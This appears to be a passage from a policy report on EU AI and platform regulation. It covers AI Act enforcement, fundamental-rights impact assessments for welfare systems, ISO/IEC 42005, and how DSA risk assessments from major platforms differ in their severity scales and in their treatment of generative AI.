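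高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* that the EU's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that some in Europe have criticized the pace and resources of enforcement.

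These powers concern the companies that develop models, so the high-risk rules matter more for a ministry that only uses them. The Act as published in 2024 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, and systems that decide who qualifies for welfare count as high-risk. The assessment should consider a claimant whom the agent wrongly rejects, but it need not consider whether the country will have enough experts in ten years.

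ISO/IEC 42005 covers a broader subject. It gives guidance on when to assess an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society, whom to involve, and what to document. An assessor could include effects on skills and wages, but the guidance concerns one system at a time, so the assessor could easily miss harm that arises only when many organizations use similar systems.

### What published assessments contain

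The DSA has produced the largest body of published assessments. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law examined three years of reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, and EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) summarizes the results. The reports often exceeded 100 pages, but many of their statements about risk were vague, and companies often gave no evidence for their claims. It was also unclear whether consulting outside groups had changed anything.

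The scales differ too. The table shows how many levels companies used in the 2024 reports that Watolla compared.

| Company | Levels of severity | Levels of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No scale | No scale |
| Snapchat | 3 | 3 |
| Pinterest | 4 | 4 |
| LinkedIn, TikTok and X | 5 | 4 |

A severity rating of 3 is the worst possible at Snapchat but the middle one at TikTok. Ratings can also be hard to interpret within one company. Facebook rated the risk from child sexual abuse material at level 5 before its safeguards and level 2 after them, but readers can tell what that drop means only if they can see how the company measured it.

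The 2026 reports pay much more attention to AI. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies had treated it as an emerging threat in 2025 but now consider how generative AI affects all kinds of harm. Google added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and AliExpress described how AI makes fake reviews harder to detect. TikTok reported labeling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year but didn't make clear what share of all AI-generated videos this was. Considering how AI affects each harm is similar to filling in one row of a cross-impact matrix. An assessor would still need to know how those harms affect one another and the use of AI.

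Regulators are better placed than any single company to study those links, because they can compare reports from all the services. They could start by requiring common scales and asking each company for the evidence behind its most important ratings. The European Commission is inviting comments until January 22, 2027, on how well the DSA works, and plans to finish its evaluation by November 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*).
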